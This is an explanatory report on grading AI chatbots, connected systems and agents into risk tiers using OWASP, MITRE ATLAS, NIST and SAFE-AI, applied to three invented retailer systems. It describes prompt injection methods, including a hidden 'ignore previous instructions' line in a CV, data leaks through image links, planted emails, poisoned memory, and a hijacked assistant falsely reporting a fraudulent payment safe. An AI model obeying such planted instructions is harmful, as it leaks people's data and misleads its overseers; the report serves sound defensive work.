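# Risk Tiers for AI Systems, from Chatbots to Autonomous Agents

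## Chatbots, connected systems and agents: what the tiers grade

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) seldom have the staff to examine every system with equal care, so many sort their systems into tiers by risk. A system's tier determines how much security review it gets and which controls it must have, meaning security measures such as approval steps, access limits or logs. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines tiers as categories of expected harm, with the responses to each fixed in advance. Setting the requirements early leaves a team less room to argue them down just before launch.

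Caputo and colleagues want tiers to rest, where possible, on estimates of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In their example, a risk manager might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm or a 1% chance of a serious one, but refuse those harms at 95% and 5%. An organisation that has just bought a chatbot has no such figures. Most security schemes of 2025 and 2026 instead grade systems by facts a reviewer can look up: what data the system can read, what actions it can take, and how far it acts without a person's approval. A system that only chats with users is usually in the bottom tier, one that reads company data in the middle, and one that acts by itself at the top.

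### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), then the one after that. A chatbot is this program with some ordinary software around it. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. Each time the user sends a message, the software adds it to the system prompt and the conversation so far, then passes the whole text to the model. The model seems to remember the conversation because it receives the earlier text again each time. A chatbot this simple has no access to private data and no tools.

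An attacker can get little except text out of such a chatbot. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares types of AI system and lists the external impact of a standalone language model as "textual impact only". The text may be offensive, help someone cause harm, or reveal the system prompt, and heavy use can run up a bill. How much any of this matters depends on the owner. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, questions whether it is really a problem if users are offended by output they deliberately sought.

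The chatbot becomes a connected system once its developers let it read private material. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which the OWASP AI Exchange divides into five stages. The system collects documents (ingestion), splits them into chunks and stores them in a searchable index (indexing), fetches the chunks that best match a question (retrieval), inserts them into the prompt (augmentation), and has the model answer from that prompt (generation). With a database, software similarly runs a query and inserts the returned rows into the prompt.

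A chatbot connected to stored files can leak them. The index rarely enforces the source system's permissions on each document, so a user may get an answer from a file they could not have opened. The model also receives retrieved text that the user doesn't see, so anyone who can get text into a shared drive, a ticket queue or a crawled web page can put words in front of the model without logging in.

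An agent has tools as well, which are functions that let the model send an email, run code or make a payment. In the cycle Su and colleagues describe, the agent passes an input to the model, and the model produces an action. If that action is a tool call, the tool's output goes back to the model to inform its next decision. The cycle can run through many steps with nobody watching. Many agents also keep a memory, so notes from one task are available in the next.

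The OWASP AI Exchange calls a system mildly agentic if it performs actions, fairly agentic if it also plans, quite agentic if it also runs in loops, and very agentic if it does all of this without human intervention. A camera that opens a door is mildly agentic on this scale, but it would not count as an agent in the narrower sense used here, which requires a system to choose and carry out actions in several steps.

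At this stage, the attacker gains the use of the tools. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the impact is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. This rule of thumb is useful because it lets a reviewer estimate harm without knowing anything about the model. Memory lets an attack persist. Su and colleagues describe poisoned memory that carries over from one task to others, so an attacker who succeeds once may not need to succeed again.

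Systems can move along this path after launch. If someone adds a document store to a chatbot in March and an email tool in June, the grade from January no longer describes the system. Caputo and colleagues recommend that organisations classify a system repeatedly, at defined points from before training until after deployment, and consider the conditions of deployment as well as the model's capabilities.

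### Prompt injection

Chatbots, connected systems and agents are all exposed to prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Suppose a museum's chatbot is instructed to discuss only opening hours. A visitor types that this rule doesn't apply today and asks for a limerick, and the chatbot writes one.

In the indirect form, the instructions are in content that the model reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

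To steal data this way, an attacker must get their own content in front of the model, the model must have access to sensitive data, and the system must have some way to send data out. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this combination the lethal trifecta and credits the programmer Simon Willison's work on it. If an owner is concerned only about leaks and the system cannot send anything to an outsider, the OWASP AI Exchange considers the threat theoretical and says it does not need to be treated.

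Exit paths are easy to overlook, though. A system that cannot send email may still display images. A manipulated model can write an answer that links to an image on the attacker's server and includes sensitive data in the web address. When the reader's browser fetches the image, the request delivers the data. So a system that changes nothing can still leak data. The OWASP AI Exchange makes the same point about RAG, where read access to sensitive documents and a rendered link are enough.

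### Why filters and training do not close the gap

Older computer systems had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by marking which part is the command and which part is only data. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier makes a comparison with the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate it. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

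A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. According to David C, inside the model there are no instructions and no data, only the next token. Developers do add role tags that label parts of the input as user text or tool output, and they train models to give user text more authority. Researchers can measure whether the model internally distinguishes text according to these tags.

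Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with a probability of about 85% when the tags were correct, 83% with the tags removed, and 85% with everything tagged as user input, which shows that the model identified the speaker by the style of the text.

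Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, so the evidence doesn't rest on one conversation in one small open model. The pattern also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Training helps models resist prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about one in 2,000 direct attacks from the company's automated attacker, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks through tools and outside content, the kind that matters for connected systems and agents, succeeded more often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

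Such rates may not be reassuring, because an outsider who can write to a company's inbox can keep trying for as long as the spam filter lets the messages through. Ye and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which human testers routinely broke models that had near-perfect benchmark scores, with success rates approaching 100%. Those models are now old, but *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

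David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. He advises reducing its likelihood and impact, and considering not using a language model at all where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly advises assuming that an injection can still get through after training and filtering, and limiting what it can do. This is the best argument for grading systems by access and agency (the range of actions a system has the permission and the equipment to take), because owners can limit what an attacker would gain even though they cannot be sure the model will never obey one.

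### Grading by use and by dangerous ability

Two better-known kinds of grading measure something else. The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their intended purpose, which the European Commission explains as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Employment, education and credit assessment are among the high-risk areas, with obligations that now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among the applications with few or no duties. A tool that ranks job applicants can therefore be legally high-risk even if it only reads CVs and cannot take actions, while an agent that pays out money may fall outside the high-risk list.

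AI laboratories grade the model itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, and the rating is for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra keeps this rating wherever it runs, even in a shop's chatbot with no tools or records, which would be in the lowest tier of a scale based on access.

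### Three systems of one retailer

Schemes are hard to compare in the abstract, so the following sections apply them to the same three invented systems, all belonging to one retailer.

System A is a shopping chatbot that anyone can use. It has no tools or access to company records, and it remembers only the current conversation. A shopper who persuades it to ignore its instructions sees some odd text on their own screen, and the next shopper starts with a clean conversation.

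The retailer's staff use System B, an assistant that answers their questions. It reads internal documents, incoming customer email and a database of personal data, but it changes nothing. It can also display web links and images in its answers, which completes the lethal trifecta: outsiders write the email, the database holds personal data, and displaying an image can send that data out. An attacker has to wait until a staff member's question brings the planted email into the prompt.

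System C is a refund agent that reads everything B reads but starts whenever an email arrives, so the sender decides when it runs. It needs no approval to send email or pay refunds of up to $200, and it remembers across sessions. The limit applies to each refund, so a hundred false claims at $200 would cost $20,000 unless another control stopped them. Sending email gives C a more direct exit path than images give B. Because C has memory, an instruction in one customer's message could still affect how it handles the next customer's.

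## Deriving three tiers from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the NIST AI RMF

A reviewer who has to grade systems A, B and C can draw on three public frameworks, though none of them sorts systems into tiers from chatbot to agent. OWASP's Top 10 lists rank risks. ATLAS, from the US research non-profit MITRE, catalogues attackers' techniques. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a process for finding and treating risks. To derive tiers, the reviewer follows NIST's process and, partway through, checks each kind of system against OWASP's risks and some of MITRE's techniques. Several decisions are the reviewer's own, including where one tier ends and the next begins.

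### OWASP's two lists

OWASP keeps one list for applications built on language models and another for agents. OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases for this edition, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote of practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and the incidents count for one-quarter.

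The vote and the incident data differed sharply on two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or if the affected companies didn't report them. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top by incident count. A risk's rank therefore shows roughly how much it worries practitioners, not how probable it is.

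Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Unbounded Consumption, in which heavy or crafted use runs up costs or exhausts a service, climbed further, from tenth to sixth, but Excessive Agency matters more for tiers. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets damaging actions follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused the malfunction. Its root causes are excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the same causes for the 2026 edition.

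System C has excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. It can email anyone, though a refund agent only needs to answer the customer who wrote. It can read the whole customer database, though a claim concerns one order. It also pays refunds without anyone's approval.

Anyone who cites these risks by number should give the year of the list, because LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is Unbounded Consumption in 2026. DeepStrike, a security company, found that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026.

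The LLM list covers a model that works as a component inside an application. OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, developed with more than 100 experts, for models that use tools and memory and act on other systems. Its entries are labelled ASI01 to ASI10, after the project's Agentic Security Initiative. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, links most of the entries to a known incident or published attack. Aikido, another security vendor, says agents needed their own list because they work through many steps and systems, take instructions in ordinary language, pick up tools and other agents while running, and reuse memory across sessions and users.

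The Agentic list also introduced the principle of least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as granting agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It extends the older principle of least privilege, which limits what an account can access. For C, least privilege would mean opening one customer's record at a time, and least agency would also mean asking whether C needs to pay refunds on its own.

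OWASP's split between components and actors lets a reviewer separate agents from the systems below them, but not a chatbot from a connected system, because the model is a component in both. The slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) has something closer to a set of tiers. Its sequence runs from consumer chatbots to company chatbots with RAG, then to single agents, groups of agents, and agents that deal with third parties over the internet. The deck presents this sequence as the way the technology developed and attaches no grades or controls to the steps. OWASP's adoption tiers are a separate scheme.

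### ATLAS and the AI RMF

MITRE organises *ATLAS* (2026) by tactic and technique. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics. The newest is Lateral Movement, in which an attacker who controls one system uses it to reach others. Under this tactic, MITRE notes that agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

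Each technique has a platform tag and a maturity tag, but neither works as a risk grade. The platform tag shows whether the technique applies to predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or ordinary enterprise systems. It separates agents from other generative systems, but it doesn't separate chatbots from connected systems because both are generative AI. The maturity tag shows how strong the evidence is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A single real incident anywhere is enough for Realized, so the tag doesn't show how likely an attack on a retailer is.

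ATLAS is still worth using alongside OWASP because their coverage only partly overlaps. Ogbanufe and Agrawal checked 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP LLM list and found "substantial but uneven alignment". Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in the ATLAS cases, while the OWASP list omits attackers' preparation. ATLAS also helps defenders see which steps an attack depends on. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and identified the chokepoint techniques that attackers relied on.

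NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it establishes what a system is and where it will operate. Measure covers testing and assessment, and Manage covers what to do about the risks. NIST says the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order, though it expects most users to begin with Map once governance is in place. It is now revising the 2023 text. A companion document from July 2024, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), applies the framework to generative AI, according to Nexurion's *NIST AI RMF 1.0*.

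Under the AI RMF, organisations categorise their systems by task and method, with classifiers, generative models and recommenders as examples. A, B and C are all generative models, so they would share a category. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) also states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

The NIST AI RMF gives one hint about priorities. Systems that deal directly with people or were trained on sensitive data may deserve higher priority at first than systems that interact only with other computers and learned from non-sensitive data. This order can conflict with the three tiers, since a shop's public chatbot could come ahead of an agent that reconfigures servers overnight. It seems reasonable for risks such as bias but would be a poor guide for security, and NIST cautions that systems with no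 human users can still have effects further downstream.

### Govern and Map: tolerance and inventory

The derivation starts with Govern because the retailer should decide how much risk it can tolerate before anyone sees a grade. NIST asks organisations to have a process for matching the amount of risk management to their risk tolerance (Govern 1.3), and to document that tolerance (Map 1.5). Suppose the retailer's directors accept odd text on a shopper's own screen but no leak of customer data to outsiders, and want a person to notice a problem before any system has lost $1,000. The frameworks supply none of these limits. The loss limit already matters for C, which could reach $1,000 with five false claims.

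Under Map, the reviewer then describes each system. NIST asks for its tasks (Map 2.1), the arrangements for human oversight (Map 3.5), and its third-party components and existing controls (Map 4). There is no heading for tools, memory or exit paths, so a reviewer who is grading agents has to add questions such as these:

- What can the system read, and can outsiders write any of it?
- What can it spend, send, delete, change or disclose?
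- By which exit paths could data leave?
- What does it remember from one session to the next?
- What starts it, and which of its actions wait for approval?
- Whose account does it use, and what does that account permit?

Asking about accounts can reveal mistakes that don't appear in a product description. For example, B's developers might write it to run only read queries but give it a database account that can also write. Only B's software would then prevent it from changing records, and an attacker who gained control of a query could alter them. The reviewer should grade that version of B as a system that can write.

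### Marking the risks

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, which suggests a rule for marking the OWASP entries. A risk is absent if the system lacks the part that the attack or failure needs. It is present in the simplest kind of system that has that part. It is amplified if more access, tools or memory make the same failure more likely or more harmful than in that simplest system. The rule and the marks below are an assessor's judgement, informed by OWASP's descriptions. OWASP doesn't publish such marks itself.

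The table assumes that the connected system searches an index of private documents, some written by outsiders, and that the agent reads the same documents and also has tools and memory. The last three rows are ATLAS techniques.

| Risk or technique | Chatbot | Connected system | Agent | What changes the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Present | Amplified | Amplified | Outsiders' text reaches the model; tools turn instructions into actions |
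| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Present | Amplified | Amplified | Private records come within reach |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Absent | Present | Amplified | Needless permission to read, then needless power to act |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Present | Amplified | Amplified | A compromised component can reach private data |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Present | Amplified | Amplified | Attackers can target indexed content as well as training data |
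| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Present | Present | Amplified | Loops and tool calls multiply the cost of one request |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Present | Present | Amplified | A wrong answer becomes a wrong action |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Present | Amplified | Amplified | Retrieved policies and tool descriptions join the system prompt |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Absent | Present | Amplified | The system has an index, then acts on what it finds there |
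| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Present | Amplified | Amplified | Displayed images and links can carry private data out |
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Absent | Present | Amplified | Planted text replaces the task |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Absent | Absent | Present | Needs tools that act |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Absent | Present | Amplified | The system has more authority than the person asking |
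| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Absent | Absent | Present | Needs tools or agents that load at runtime |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Absent | Absent | Present | Needs the ability to run code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Absent | Present | Amplified | Poisoned documents, then poisoned memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Absent | Absent | Present | Needs more than one agent |
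| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Absent | Absent | Present | One error sets off further automatic actions |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Absent | Present | Amplified | Staff believe a planted claim, then approve an action because of it |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Absent | Absent | Present | Needs freedom to act outside the task |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Present | Present | Present | Attackers can study public models and data in every case |
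| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Absent | Absent | Present | Needs an agent's memory or conversation thread |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Absent | Absent | Present | Needs an agent's settings |

Eight of the ten LLM risks change between the chatbot and the connected system, and four change between the connected system and the agent. On the Agentic list, four risks change at the first step and all ten at the second. The LLM list is therefore most useful for showing the effect of adding private data, and the Agentic list for showing the effect of adding tools. This pattern partly reflects the lists' design, since OWASP wrote the Agentic list for agents.

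Some of the marks are open to argument. A strict reader could mark Excessive Agency as absent from a connected system, because such a system takes no damaging actions. It is marked present here because OWASP counts losses of confidentiality among the effects, and a system with needless read permissions can cause those. Goal Hijack is also borderline. Sotiropoulos and colleagues link it to EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which a hidden prompt in an email could make the assistant leak data without a click from the victim. B has much the same weakness, although it is not an agent. Sotiropoulos's slides also include poisoned RAG stores under ASI06, so parts of the Agentic list also apply to connected systems.

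Adding up the marks would produce a misleading score because the entries overlap. TechRepublic describes how a goal hijack can lead to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the result. One planted email could cause all four in C and be counted four times. The marks also go no higher than "amplified", so prompt injection gets the same mark in B, where it can leak data, and in C, where it can also trigger payments.

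OWASP's ranks don't work as weights either. Improper Output Handling fell to tenth and last place in 2026, but the entry now covers software that automatically fetches outside images and links from a model's answer. In B, customer data could leave the database through those fetches, so this risk is among the first that the retailer should fix.

The ATLAS rows help assign tiers only where they differ across A, B and C. MITRE tags the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts as Realized and applies it to predictive, generative and agentic AI. A defender should know about it, but it gives no reason to put A, B and C in different tiers.

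The three systems fit their columns closely. A has the eight LLM risks in the chatbot column and none from the Agentic list. B matches the connected column. Unlike a general agent, C has no tool for running code and works alone, so ASI05 and ASI07 don't apply. ASI04 applies if C loads third-party tools while it runs, which the reviewer would have to check with its developers.

### Measure: testing the marks

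A mark records that something could go wrong, and under Measure the retailer finds out how easily it does. NIST advises starting with the most significant risks and documenting any that will not or cannot be measured (Measure 1.1). It also calls for tests in conditions similar to real use (Measure 2.3), and regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers (Measure 1.3). MITRE has been developing ready-made attacks for such tests, and as of May 2026 it planned to release the code publicly. Its first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with scripts that let a tester swap in different models (MITRE, 2026).

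Testing A is quick. Testers try to get it off topic, extract its system prompt and run up its bill. For B, they could send the company an email with a hidden instruction telling B to send an invented customer's details to a test server through an image link. A tester with an ordinary staff account then asks B a question likely to retrieve the email. If the details reach the test server, B can leak data. The tester should also ask B about a file that the account has no permission to open.

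C needs more tests because it can do more. Testers might send it false claims just under $200 and see when anyone notices, or plant an instruction in one customer's message and check whether C treats the next customer differently.

Good test results are harder to interpret than bad ones. If a planted instruction works once, the attack path exists. But if testers send C the same instruction 100 times and it never works, the true success rate could still be about 3%, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, an attacker who sent another 100 emails would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker could also use wording that the testers never tried.

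For this reason, test results can raise a system's tier in this derivation but not lower it. This is again a judgement, and it departs somewhat from NIST's definition of risk, in which a lower probability means a lower risk. A drawback is that a team that has worked hard to protect its agent gets the same tier as one that hasn't. The retailer could reward the careful team in another way, for example by retesting its system less often. A lower tier would mean relying on the model to keep resisting attacks, and there is only weak evidence that models can.

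### Manage: from marks to tiers and controls

NIST asks organisations to prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources (Manage 1.2), and then to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept them (Manage 1.3). It doesn't ask for tiers. The following rule turns the marks into three tiers. Sensitive tools are those that spend, send, delete, change or disclose something on someone's authority. A system is in tier 1 if it can reach no private data and has no sensitive tools, tier 2 if it reads private data but has no sensitive tools, and tier 3 if it has any sensitive tools. So A is in tier 1, B in tier 2 and C in tier 3.

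NIST also says that organisations should stop developing and deploying a system that presents an unacceptable level of risk until they can manage that risk. The tiers don't cover this outcome. B and C both exceed what the directors said they would accept, so neither should run in its present form, whatever its tier.

A needs few controls. To deal with Unbounded Consumption, the retailer can limit each visitor's requests and cap the monthly bill. It should also assume that anyone can extract the system prompt, and keep passwords and other secrets out of it. The directors have accepted the remaining risk, which is odd text on one shopper's screen.

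B needs the same controls, plus some for its data. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists authorisation before retrieval among OWASP's recommendations. For B, this means checking that the person asking is allowed to open a document before any of it enters the prompt. The retailer should also stop B from displaying images and links that point to outside addresses. This closes the known exit path for data and brings B within the directors' tolerance, provided tests find no other path.

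Least agency helps most with C. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises giving agents as few tools as possible and keeping each tool's functions and permissions to a minimum. A tool that only replies to the sender could replace C's general email tool. C could also be allowed to open only the record for a single order, which would limit what a reply can disclose. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP also recommends human approval for sensitive, irreversible actions, and paying money to a stranger is nearly irreversible.

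Sotiropoulos adds controls for memory and for runaway behaviour. For C, these would mean keeping each customer's memory separate, checking content before C stores it, limiting how fast C can act, and logging what it does and why. NIST also asks that someone have the means and responsibility to switch off a system that misbehaves (Manage 2.4).

Permissions alone would not protect C, because an attacker can misuse a tool without exceeding them. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items". An attacker persuades the agent that valid records are old, and the agent deletes them with permissions it properly holds. A false refund of $200 is also within C's limit. A limit on the total would help. If C had to stop once it had paid out $800 since a person last checked its refunds, false claims could not reach the directors' $1,000 before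 someone looked.

For other systems, a reviewer can look up controls in OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and MITRE's. MITRE's SAFE-AI and NIST's control overlays offer more detailed ways to choose controls.

A control can change a system's tier only if it changes the facts recorded under Map. If the retailer removes C's refund and email tools, C can no longer pay or send anything, and it becomes a tier 2 system. Keeping the tools and adding a filter for suspicious emails would leave C in tier 3, because C could still do everything it could before. The risk that remains after treatment belongs in a separate record, which NIST also asks for (Manage 1.4).

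### Where to draw the lines

The frameworks don't require three tiers, and a reviewer could defend two or five. The order of A, B and C is better supported than the boundaries between them. C can read everything that B can, and it can also act. B has every risk that A has, plus those that come with private data. A is riskier in one respect, because any member of the public can run up its bill, while only staff can query B. A spending cap removes most of that difference.

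This report draws the line between tiers 1 and 2 at private data, but it could also be drawn at any retrieval. A version of A that answers from the retailer's public product pages has an index, so Vector and Embedding Weaknesses are present, but it has no secrets to leak. Tier 1 seems right as long as only trusted staff can edit those pages. If the index includes customer reviews, outsiders can plant instructions in them, which the system may then retrieve into the prompt when other shoppers ask questions. The harm would still be mostly bad text, but a cautious reviewer might move the system to tier 2 because one attacker could now reach many shoppers.

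The case for moving B is stronger. As built, it has the lethal trifecta, and a leaked customer database might cost the retailer more than a long run of $200 refunds. The retailer might recover some of the refunds, but it can't recall leaked data. A reviewer who cares most about privacy could reasonably put B in tier 3 until the retailer blocks outside images. But many office assistants read email and display links, so the top tier would fill up and each system in it would get less attention. Keeping B in tier 2 and making the block on images a condition of launch gets most of the benefit with less crowding in tier 3.

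C stays in tier 3 even if a clerk has to confirm each refund and each email, because approval can fail. OWASP lists Human-Agent Trust Exploitation for this reason. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker uses a poisoned memory entry to influence an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the finance operator approves the fraudulent payment. A clerk who sees only C's summary of a claim would be in the same position. One could still draw the line at human approval and put C in tier 2, since it would do nothing by itself, and a retailer whose clerks check each claim against the original order would have some grounds to do so.

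The rule works less well for systems that don't build on one another as A, B and C do. An agent that books meeting rooms is in tier 3 because it changes records, while an assistant that reads staff medical files is in tier 2. Few people would say the agent needs the stricter review. The reviewer could allow exceptions based on impact radius, the most harm that one failure could plausibly cause, and write down the reason for each. That would put the two systems in a more sensible order, but the tier would then depend on an estimate of harm as well as on facts that a reviewer can look up, and reviewers might disagree about the estimate.

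## Choosing security controls for each kind of system: MITRE SAFE-AI and NIST's overlays

A retailer that knows a system's tier still has to decide which security controls to use. US federal agencies have an established method for this. A reviewer first estimates how much harm a security failure could do, which determines a standard set of controls, and then adjusts that set to the kind of technology. Because the method separates these two judgements, it would handle the meeting-room agent and the medical-files assistant better than a three-tier rule does. In April 2025, MITRE published a way to make this adjustment for AI. NIST started its own version that summer and has so far released only a concept paper and an outline.

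### SP 800-53, its baselines and overlays

The controls come from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue usually called SP 800-53. It covers threats such as hostile attacks, human error and natural disasters. Each control has a code. For example, AC-06 is Least Privilege, in the access control family. Some controls have enhancements, which are more specific additions identified by a second number.

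No organisation needs every control, so NIST publishes three baselines (low, moderate and high) as starting sets. An organisation chooses one based on how serious the consequences would be if the system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, Access Enforcement is in all three baselines, Least Privilege is in moderate and high, and Penetration Testing is only in high. A retailer doesn't have to use any of this, but nothing in the method is specific to government.

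System A would get the low baseline, because it holds nothing private and the shop can trade without it. Systems B and C would get at least moderate, because either could leak the customer database. C's ability to pay refunds probably doesn't raise it to high. A $20,000 loss would hurt the retailer, but the high baseline is for severe or catastrophic harm.

An overlay then adapts the controls to a technology, a mission or an environment. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for a particular application, and fill in values the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. Overlays are older than the current interest in AI. *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023) advises federal staff who manage IT in laboratories or factories that they probably need to apply overlays.

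These steps belong to NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF), which is separate from the AI RMF despite the similar name. NIST designed the RMF to work for any information system without modification, so AI-specific advice has to come from elsewhere.

### SAFE-AI, followed from an email to a control

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) wrote *SAFE-AI* for MITRE to advise on choosing security controls for AI systems, when NIST had not yet issued a control catalogue revised for AI. They kept the seven steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF) and added material to the Prepare, Select and Assess steps.

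SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements. The environment is the infrastructure, network, computing and storage. The AI platform is the application software, AI software and operating system. The AI model is the program that turns input into output, and AI data is the data used to train and tune it. A table lists threats, most of them linked to an ATLAS technique, and gives the relevant SP 800-53 controls for each element and the risk that remains once those controls are in place.

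Suppose a reviewer is choosing controls against a planted email in System B. The email enters through the software that retrieves text and builds the prompt, so the affected element is the AI platform. It isn't AI data in this sense, because nobody trains the model on it. The threat is Indirect Prompt Injection, which Kressel and colleagues link to the ATLAS technique AML.T0051. They list six controls for it, all under the AI platform. The last column below gives one reasonable way to apply each control to B.

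| Control | Starts at baseline | Possible use in System B |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06 Least Privilege | Moderate | Retrieve only what the person asking may open |
| AU-06 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Low | Review records of what B retrieved and for whom |
| CM-05 Access Restrictions for Change | Low | Limit who can alter B's instructions and connections |
| SI-03 Malicious Code Protection | Low | Scan incoming email and attachments |
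| SI-04 System Monitoring | Low | Raise an alert when an answer contains an outside link |
| SI-10 Information Input Validation | Moderate | Strip hidden text before it enters the prompt |

The assessor then interviews the system's owner. Kressel and colleagues supply questions for each control, along with model answers that have blanks to fill in. Under AC-06, one question asks what limits prevent the chat plugin from reaching sensitive information. B's owner could not fill in that blank, because B can read the database of personal data no matter who is asking. Under AU-06, the assessor asks what records the platform keeps when someone accesses sensitive information. The interview identifies a gap to close under AC-06 and possibly a second one in the logs.

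In the table's column on remaining risk, Kressel and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking prompt may still work. This is consistent with the evidence on filters and training. Of the six controls, AC-06 probably protects B the most, because it reduces what an attacker can steal even when SI-03 and SI-10 miss the email.

The example also shows a weakness of choosing controls one threat at a time. B leaks data by displaying an image, and none of the six controls directly blocks that leak. The control that does, AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement, is in a different row of the table, for Sensitive Information Disclosure. A reviewer who looked up only prompt injection would miss the easiest fix for B.

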